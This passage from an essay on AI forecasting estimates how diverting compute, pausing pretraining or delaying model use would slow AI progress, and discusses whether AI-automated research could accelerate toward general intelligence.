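If Gundlach and colleagues are right, though, a good idea may look unimpressive until somebody has enough chips to test it. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of training models to reason at length, which would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Computing power funded by advertising could then make each remaining researcher more likely to recognise the missing idea. If it doubled each researcher's chance, the 100 researchers in the second case would search as fast as 200, and the expected time to arrival would fall from 22.1 years to 13.7.

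The argument for advertising still fails if the missing idea lies outside neural networks, because more chips would not help anyone notice a better cognitive architecture that the people with chips never try.

### Six weeks that cost three days

A recent decision at Anthropic shows why delaying one project can delay the field much less. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

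Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because the delay happens only once and research continues during it. If methods improve tenfold a year, six weeks of research makes the same chips about 30% more effective, so the training run starts late but produces a better model. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

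Repeated waits cause a longer delay than a single one. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that continuing this throughout would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a longer wait. The delay is roughly twice the wait because slower research on one model also holds up the next. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind, and this limits the delay.

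Permanently taking away computing has a larger effect and is a better comparison with advertising. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing that AI companies use to make their models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing this way. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

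The simple formula gives a similar answer. Going from 64% to 15% removes 77% of the computing for this work, which causes a delay of about 11 months if computing grows fivefold a year. The close match is partly luck, since the forecast includes AI systems that do research and the formula doesn't. But both calculations suggest that even a drastic diversion of computing would cause a delay of only around a year, so a delay of five or ten years would need another cause, such as slower growth or a missing idea.

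### If AI does the research

All these estimates change if AI systems take over AI research. Better methods would then let more of these systems run on the same chips, and the additional systems would find still better methods.

Whether this speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months, and each doubling lets twice as many AI researchers run. If r is 2, the next two doublings take 2.8 months and then 2 months, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, they take 8 months and then 16, so progress keeps slowing.

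Epoch AI reports that estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, the dividing line. The report's author doubts that progress would accelerate wildly, because the gains from past methods depended so much on growing computing power, which AI researchers can't produce just by thinking. Davidson replies that this dependence probably makes little difference to AI companies' estimates, because the companies are likely to compare each new model with a recent one. In his hypothetical example, a year's gain falls only from threefold to 2.5-fold once he removes the effect of larger training runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues that a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop the acceleration until its late stages.

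If progress does accelerate, differences in the earlier growth rate matter less. Suppose AI takes over research after a thousandfold increase in computing, and the rest of the way to general intelligence then takes one year. The total is 6 years if computing grows fourfold a year, and 11 if it grows twofold. If advertising money made this difference, it would save five years, instead of ten without the acceleration. A fixed loss of computing before AI takes over research would still delay everything afterward by the same number of months.

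The missing-idea model's estimates change even more. If 1,000 AI researchers join the search, each with the same 0.05% yearly chance of success as a person, the expected wait falls from 10 years to 20 months. Losing 100 of the 200 people to advertising then adds two months instead of ten years. Because AI researchers run on chips, the money that advertising spends on chips also helps the search for ideas directly.

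But if AI systems can't come up with the missing kind of idea, the extra thousand add nothing and the waits stay at 10 and 20 years. Larson's argument about guessing at explanations implies this. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 make it hard to believe that AI systems have no chance of finding such an idea, but a computer can check a proof in a day, and nobody has a comparable test for a new route to general intelligence.
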